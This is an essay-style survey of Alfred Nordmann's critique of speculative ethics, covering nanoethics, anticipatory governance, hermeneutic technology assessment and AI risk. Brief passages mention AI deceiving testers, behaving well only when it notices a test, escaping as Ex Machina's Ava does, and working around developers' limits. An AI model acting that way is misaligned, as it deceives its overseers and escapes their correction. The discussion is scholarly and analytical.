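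Nordmann finds the same shift in a 2006 essay in which Bostrom discussed human-level AI. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without such AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, and that it is therefore important to consider intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thinks Bostrom infers that the two outcomes are equally probable because neither is certain. One sentence can be read that way, since Bostrom calls the assumption that AI is impossible or thousands of years away "at least as unwarranted" as its opposite. But Bostrom's conclusion requires only that such machines be probable enough to matter. Nordmann replied, without examining the state of AI research, that they remained "incredible", and later events have supported Bostrom's view more than his.

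Nordmann takes the response to global warming as his model of how to reason properly about the future. Politicians and the public first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any new capability or breakthrough. Then they looked for ways to slow or stop it. Nobody, he says, was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. The contrast is a little too neat, because coastal planners do have to prepare for sea levels that nobody has yet seen. But it still gives readers a usable way to test an argument, by asking whether it leads people to check the evidence for its first clause.

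### Scarce concern and unimaginable selves

Nordmann thought ethical concern was a scarce resource, so even speculation openly presented as an "if" could waste it. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes send signals into the brain. It can relieve tremors and severe depression at the flick of a switch, but it can also alter a patient's mood. He thought this deserved attention, as did radio tags in "smart" environments and new materials, which might matter as much as plastics had. These are sensible candidates, but he has no evidence that the enhancement debate drew attention away from them. A striking vision may also bring people into ethics who would not have been interested in more ordinary technologies such as radio tags.

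Nordmann also argues, more radically, that we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as other than we are. He credits the strongest form of this argument to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. If a human being is a more or less integrated bundle of body, mind, history and purposes, we have no standpoint from which to say what a better humanity would be. Nordmann asks whether we would be better off with more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up.

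We can understand a person's wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould because we know about practice and ambition. Somebody who wants the result without the practice has to look at the self as an engineer would, as a set of functions to improve one at a time, so that strong becomes stronger and smart becomes smarter. Nordmann thinks the usual debate about whether the improvements would do more harm than good can begin only once the self is seen this way.

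This is the weakest of his arguments. A person who is losing her memory can want a better one without having a theory of human perfection, and wanting it to be a little better than it ever was seems intelligible too. Nordmann undercuts the argument himself when he defends thought experiments later in the paper. He says that few questions reveal more about us than whether we would choose our own body and mind if we were free to choose, but anyone who tries to answer that question has to imagine being different.

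He instead wants vision assessment, the study of what is promised of a technology, how credible the promise is and what we can learn from it about the present. He borrows the idea from Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology. It replaces the question of what the future will bring with that of why we should accept a particular promise now, which people today can answer by their own values. Nordmann argues that if they try to judge the future itself, they end up appealing to a fixed human nature, deciding paternalistically for people not yet born, or giving up judging.

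At the end, he worries that he may have dismissed reasonable extrapolations along with the wild ones. He therefore proposes asking whether a scenario is used to justify research that is currently being funded. This test is practical, but it admits even remote visions, including human-level AI, if laboratories receive money to pursue them.

### Two shorter attacks

Nordmann reached a wider audience in June 2008, when the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his *Singular Simplicity* in a special report on the singularity, the idea that accelerating technology will soon produce superintelligent machines and transform human life. He denies that there is any acceleration to extrapolate (Nordmann 2008). His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, plastics and the computer, and in her lifetime child mortality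 in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the birth-control pill. He adds that the steep rise in productivity since 1750 shows the spread of capitalism, and that economic growth differs from technical progress.

The grandmother example is vivid but weak evidence, because the result depends on which inventions one counts. One reader answered with a long list from about 1957 onwards, including heart pacemakers, satellites and the internet. The same reader noticed a bigger gap in Nordmann's argument, which is that he hardly discusses whether somebody can build an AI that improves itself. The singularity depends on that, while past acceleration would support it but isn't necessary for it.

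His explanation of why the idea spreads is more original. Experts are sceptical of wild claims in their own disciplines. But in a large collaboration, the electronics engineer has to trust the physiologist, the physicist has to trust the cognitive scientist, and all of them want to believe that their contributions will add up to something wonderful. So "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". He had already worried that nanoscale research had no theoretical language for its own limits, and this explanation adds a reason why nobody in the project would be keen to supply one.

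The following year he turned to the ethicists' incentives with Arie Rip, who studied science policy at the University of Twente. In a famous 2003 article, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009 nanotechnology ethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argue that ethics had now moved too far ahead of the science. They write that the most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, because serious discussion of a technology's dangers makes its power more believable.

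Nordmann and Rip give an example from medicine, where ethicists had worried that nanotechnology would let doctors diagnose diseases they couldn't treat. But more measurements only lead to a diagnosis if somebody can link them causally to a disease, and that link was often missing. Remote monitoring was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals, but nanoethicists had paid it little attention. Nordmann and Rip recommend that ethicists examine the quality of promises and how the media and university press offices present them. They also want ethicists to treat nanotechnologies one by one, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions.

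### Roache and Grunwald reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache had answered "If and Then" in 2008. She focused on the claim that speculation wastes ethical concern, and she thought speculation was a red herring. She argued that ethicists should attend to whatever matters most, and that likelihood is only part of that. A bad enough outcome can merit preparation even if it is very unlikely. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives carries the same number of expected deaths as the certain loss of a thousand. She added that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

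Nordmann and Rip cite Roache among those who want early reflection on profound changes. To the related argument that it is better to worry about something irrelevant than to be caught unprepared, they reply that this overlooks the time taken from other questions. They are right, but their reply already weighs competing uses of time, as Roache does. Both sides then have to compare how likely and how severe each problem is and what early attention would change, and a remote danger may turn out to deserve priority. Her reply therefore shows that scarcity is not a general reason to ignore improbable futures.

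This calculation does much less to answer the objection about foreshortening. It needs a probability, and people who have quietly dropped the "if" have assumed one close to 1. Nordmann could also say that for many of these futures nobody has a probability reliable enough to use. Roache mentions his complaint about inflated likelihoods but sets it aside. She also sets aside the argument about imagining ourselves as other than we are, which she suspects concerns a problem that doesn't exist.

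Grunwald's 2010 reply was friendlier. He examined the critics' arguments and proposed replacing the label "speculative nanoethics" with "explorative philosophy of nanotechnology" for much of this work. Besides telling people what to do, thinking about distant futures can clarify concepts or show how much anyone knows about the future in question. This answers the charge that such work is worthless if the technology never comes. Nordmann had already conceded much of this when he wrote that philosophers may take improbable scenarios seriously enough to learn from them without believing them. His objection still applies under the new name whenever someone moves from exploring a future to demanding action on it, and Roache's question about how bad the outcome would be then becomes relevant again too.

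## Anticipation, interpretation and artificial intelligence, 2010 to 2026

### Preparing without predicting

After 2010 Nordmann argued mostly with colleagues whose political values he shared. David Guston, an American political scientist, and others had proposed "anticipatory governance", in which researchers and citizens explore where a technology might lead while it is still in the laboratory, so that society can steer it. Under a related European programme, responsible innovation, scientists were to align their work with public values from the start. Both seemed to require some knowledge of the future. In 2014 Nordmann set out fifteen remarks against that idea in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*.

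He begins with physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. Many let go directly above the spot and missed, because inertia kept the ball moving forwards. Basketball players hardly need the law of inertia to time the release correctly. The students could have used it to calculate the ball's path, but they were bad at anticipating when to let go.

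Nordmann grants that it is always good to be prepared. Firefighters rehearse for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and pilots for engine failure in a thunderstorm. They know such things can happen because similar things have happened before, so they are studying the present world, extended a little in time. Institutions prepare well when they take little for granted, adapt easily and learn fast, and he thinks historians can help them more than scenarios can. He uses fracking as a cautionary example. The technique was old, but it surprised policy makers and technology assessors because they were watching for the latest scientific developments.

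Nordmann denies that anyone can anticipate a world that new technology has made profoundly different from ours. He argues that by the time a technology has become part of daily life, the people who live with it will have changed too, and will judge it by values that developed along with it. We don't know those values, and if we apply our own, we treat those people paternalistically.

As in "If and Then", Nordmann uses global warming as the contrasting case. Rising sea levels follow from trends that scientists can already measure, so they belong to the present world. Mind-reading devices presuppose breakthroughs that nobody has made, so he calls it incoherent to ask now what they will do to privacy. He thinks we can still discuss mind reading as a picture of another way of living and decide whether we would like it, much as a tourist weighs up a foreign country's customs. But he thinks we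 shouldn't treat it as something already on its way.

This border is less firm than he needs it to be. Alongside the pilots and firefighters he lists the possibility of cloning a human being, which nobody had done. Presumably the cloned sheep counts as an earlier version, but then the border depends on how close a version has to be. He also places solar-powered aeroplanes among the things that exist only as hopes and promises, although one had crossed the United States in 2013. Brain-machine interfaces are on the same list, but paralysed patients were already using them in his own example from 2007. His argument about changed values would also count against ordinary long-term planning. People's values shift over forty years with or without new devices, and we don't usually think it paternalistic to build a reservoir for them.

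Guston replies, as Nordmann reports it, that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future to concentrate on the present may help present injustices continue. Guston also thinks that people exercise their freedom when they try to anticipate. Nordmann suspects that they instead confirm their dependence on technology, since they end up bracing for whatever laboratories are said to be bringing. He would rather people treat the future as a standard, an idea of a more just world that obliges them to act now even if nobody can say how to reach it.

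Nordmann and Guston may disagree less than this suggests. In his 2014 article "Understanding 'anticipatory governance'", Guston describes anticipation as practising a capacity rather than guessing what is coming. On that account, a scenario works like a flight simulator. Nordmann could reply that engineers model the simulator on engines they know, and that rehearsing with an imagined technology may only make people more credulous. Whether it does is largely an empirical question, and answering it would require comparing institutions that had rehearsed with institutions that had not.

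### Hermeneutic technology assessment

Nordmann's alternative, developed with Armin Grunwald, is hermeneutic technology assessment. Technology assessment is the organised study of what a technology may do to society, usually to advise a government or parliament. The hermeneutic kind interprets what images of the future mean today. Nordmann and Grunwald set out the programme in a short 2017 conference paper and again in *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology*, edited by Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand (2023). In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) define its object as "present futures", the pictures of the future that people hold now, because the "future present", the actual state of the world at some later date, is out of reach. They say this approach corrects and extends the older kind of assessment, which tries to trace consequences.

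In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. A forecaster would ask when machines beyond human control might arrive, how likely that is and whether six months would help. Bylieva and Nordmann (2025), in *Ontolytic Effects of AI*, instead examine what the letter does in the present. They find it unclear whether the letter is a warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task, or an advertisement that it is near. They also draw on Maximilian Braun and Ruth Müller, who had noticed that prophets of boundless growth and prophets of extinction tell much the same story, in which AI is at the forefront of civilisation and the public are bystanders.

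This is useful to notice, but it doesn't show whether the letter was right, because a warning can be true or false whether the people issuing it are sincere or stand to profit. To judge the letter, someone still has to make the forecast, or at least decide that nobody can.

There is also a practical worry. Sand (2023), in *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA*, asks whether the project fits the basic commitments of technology assessment. Officials commission assessments to help them make decisions, and an account of what their contemporaries hope and fear may not tell them whether to license a product. But officials often have to consider promised technologies long before any product exists. A ministry deciding whether to fund research into mind reading could learn a lot from asking what people want from it and who says it will soon be possible.

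The 2023 volume also contains a debate on precaution between Nordmann, the social epistemologist Steve Fuller and four others, including René von Schomberg, who helped develop responsible innovation. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview published by the Breakthrough Institute, Fuller argues for replacing the precautionary principle with the "proactionary principle", which he takes from the futurist Max More. Remedios and Dusek (2018), in *Proactionary and precautionary principles and welfare state 2.0*, write that the proactionary principle favours taking risks, while the precautionary principle favours conserving nature.

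Nordmann leans towards an unusual kind of precaution. In the 2014 paper he recommends that we hope for the best, brace for the worst and track the consequences of our decisions as they become visible. Most versions of the precautionary principle allow a government to act before it has proof of harm, which requires somebody to imagine the harm first. Nordmann's version relies more on vigilance. Vigilance suits a chemical whose effects build up slowly, but it offers little protection against a failure that is irreversible by the time anyone can see it. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the two principles differ less than they seem to when people have to make policy with them, and that letting any principle settle decisions in advance undermines our autonomy. For similar reasons, Nordmann distrusts scenarios that seem to settle the future for us.

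### Two kinds of machine intelligence

Nordmann's fullest statement on AI is about films. It appeared in Russian as *Научно-фантастическое изображение антропоморфного и машинного искусственного интеллекта* (Nordmann 2022), and in 2023 as "Science Fictions of Humanoid and Machinic AI". He starts by comparing factory robots, which may have many arms and usually need no legs, with humanoid robots, which have a face and two hands. We judge factory robots by the work they do and humanoid robots by their likeness to us. Both kinds of robot exist side by side, but he says that machinic AI has replaced humanoid AI.

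Humanoid AI is based on the assumption that intelligence means human intelligence. Its builders gave computers dictionaries and definitions so that the machines could handle concepts, and its philosophers worried about whether a machine could be conscious. Nordmann thinks that this project had its best years in the 1970s and 1980s and achieved little. Machinic AI works without concepts, using statistical patterns in masses of data. Machine translation became much better once engineers stopped trying to represent meanings. He considers statistical thinking foreign to us. His example is a drug that works for 68 per cent of cancer patients. People have never agreed on whether this means that a particular patient has a 68 per cent chance. The foreignness also shows when a system that recognises images better than we do makes a mistake that no human would make.

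He finds the same change in Hollywood. In *Blade Runner* (1982) artificial people called replicants want to know why they must die so soon, and one of them, near death himself, spares the man sent to kill him. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) a robot child wants only his mother's love. The audience sides with the machines, which come to seem more human than the people around them. *Ex Machina* (2015) turns out to be about a robot, Ava, who is testing whether she can fake consciousness well enough to win the trust of the young man testing her for it, and use him to escape. In *Her* (2013) a man falls in love with the voice assistant on his phone and discovers that she understands a great many other people too.

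The newer films reverse the older ones' lesson about trust. People in the older films mistakenly refuse recognition to a machine that deserves it, whereas the men in the newer ones mistakenly grant it because of behaviour that the machine uses to get its way or offers to everybody. Nordmann doesn't turn this into advice, but it would follow that users can infer very little from a machine's warmth about how it will act when its goals conflict with theirs.

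Nordmann says that such films teach us about the fears and wishes of our contemporaries and nothing about the actual course of technology. Ava is an awkward case for this view. People who evaluate AI models now look for systems that behave well because they have noticed a test, and anyone who reads the film only as evidence of fears and wishes will overlook that it also describes a design problem. The distinction between humanoid and machinic has aged quickly. Nordmann's revised text is dated 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a statistical machine that people talk to as if it were a person. ChatGPT is machinic by his definitions, yet it revived the old questions about humanoid machines.

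### Language models and existential risk

Since then he has written about AI mostly with Daria Bylieva, his colleague in St. Petersburg and at *Technology and Language*. In 2023 they published an article on AI and the metaphor of the divine. In their 2025 article, they borrow the word "ontolytic" from the literary scholars Darko Suvin and Stefan Gammel to describe how AI loosens categories that had seemed natural, such as authorship. A language model can produce a text in somebody's voice, but only a person can issue it in his or her own name, and until recently hardly anyone had reason to separate the two. With Karina Vida, they develop this idea in "Author and Scribe", a chapter for a forthcoming volume on AI ethics that Nordmann is editing with Wang Guoyu and Carl Mitcham.

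Most of the 2025 article is about culture. An image generator asked for an Indian person draws an old man with a beard and an orange turban. A Russian one, asked in Russian for "our great country", produced the American flag and the Statue of Liberty. Bylieva and Nordmann argue that developers can't simply correct such results, because the results come from the technology's dependence on existing material, much of it in English. They give a similar explanation for the left-leaning, somewhat green answers that researchers have found in ChatGPT. They say that the model is built to be friendly, and that left-wing positions call for nice things while conservative ones often call for hard choices. This explanation is ingenious, but they don't test it against the simpler possibility that the model learned these preferences from the people who rated its answers.

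Nordmann has published no argument about whether AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and his publication list, which runs to 2026, has no title on the subject. He comes closest when he and Bylieva discuss the pause letter. They treat warnings of catastrophe as part of an anxious public mood and as one of the forces that push responsible innovation aside. They don't estimate the danger or give any reason to think it small.

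### What became of the examples of 2007

In "If and Then", Nordmann had attacked the forecast that brain implants would be as fast as speech by 2020, and the forecast proved wrong. In 2021 a group at Stanford reported that a paralysed man could write about 90 characters, or 18 words, a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting. Two years later Francis Willett and colleagues decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error rate of 23.8 per cent. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reduced the error rate to 2.5 per cent with the same size of vocabulary. Their participant, a man with motor neurone disease, conversed through the device at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary speech.

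Implants did get much faster, as the visionaries predicted, though they got the year wrong. If Nordmann thought that spelling a few letters a minute was near the limit, he was wrong. These devices still count as therapeutic under his distinction, because the patient has to try to speak or write.

A 2025 study in *Cell* by Erin Kunz and colleagues comes closer to mind reading. Four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying sentences, and in the best case the decoder got 74 per cent of the words right. It also picked up some numbers while participants counted silently, although they hadn't been asked to say anything to themselves. The researchers therefore tested safeguards, one of which keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of a password. Nordmann can still say that no one has read a mind, because silently pronounced words are only part of thought. But he had called it incoherent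 to ask about mental privacy in advance, and engineers now have to design a medical device to protect it.

The other examples are more mixed. No one has conquered ageing, and life expectancy is still below 90 in every country, whereas a newspaper had promised 110 for the 2030s. Nordmann wanted ethicists to study deep-brain stimulation for severe depression instead. He was right that the technology existed, but he took its promise on trust, and it has disappointed as well. In a controlled trial of 90 patients, published in 2017, 20 per cent of those receiving stimulation had improved substantially after six months, against 17 per cent of those whose devices were off.

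Recent progress in AI counts against Nordmann's views. In late 2026 AI systems work as agents and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved mathematical conjectures open for generations. Nordmann called human-level machines "incredible" in 2007, and in 2025 he and Bylieva still wrote that a technology which can only process accumulated cultural material offers "no genuine novelty". But human mathematicians also make new proofs from existing mathematics, so very little of their work would be novel by that standard.

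These were doubts about feasibility, which events can refute. His separate objection to method is that people who begin with "if" and end with "must" reason badly even when the machine arrives on time, just as winning a bet does not show that the bet was sensible. Events can, however, weaken his claim that early speculation wastes ethical concern. If people who worried about uncontrollable AI before it was fashionable left concepts and tests that engineers now use, some of that concern was useful.

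### The critique in arguments about AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, apply the critique to AI. They cite Nordmann on the foreshortened conditional and borrow from the vision assessment that he and Grunwald had promoted. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for work on AI and existential risk and narrowed the 233 results to 81 articles, each read by at least two of them. They found many calculated dates and probabilities. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another that human-level AI will be an existential risk as soon as it exists. Almost none of the articles discuss the chips, money or politics that such a future would depend on.

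Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible developments that policy makers must prioritize. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they show that the arguments in a body of literature are careless, and its conclusions could still be true. They also covered only indexed journals, which leaves out much of the technical work in which researchers test actual models, and they concede that the databases miss some views in the field.

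Leonard Dung, whose work is among the 81 articles, makes an argument that is harder to dismiss on Nordmann's terms because it starts from existing machines. In a 2023 paper in *Synthese*, he describes language models and game-playing programs that already pursue goals their designers did not intend. He notes that such misalignment is hard to detect and repair, and argues that it becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

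Nordmann's work can therefore support opposite conclusions about AI risk today. Someone who stresses his point that concern is scarce will say that we should still direct it to present systems, including the stereotypes they spread, the few companies that own them, and the users who mistake a voice for a friend. Someone who applies his tests literally will find that AI risk now meets them. In 2007 he was willing to examine a scenario if people used it to justify research that was being funded, and Bylieva and Nordmann report that by 2023 all the big technology companies had announced that they meant to build AGI. In 2014 he approved of preparing for accidents like ones that had already happened, and AI agents have already deceived their testers and worked around their developers' limits.

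The literal reading seems better for loss of control over the kind of agent that companies now run. Training for that is more like practising in a flight simulator than debating the ethics of immortality. The literal reading is less convincing for claims about what people would want in a world remade by superintelligent machines, where Nordmann's point about changed values still applies. Dung's step from today's small failures to the permanent disempowerment of humanity falls somewhere between these two cases. He has to show that failures grow with capability faster than people learn to catch them, and he could still end up treating that hypothesis as a fact.
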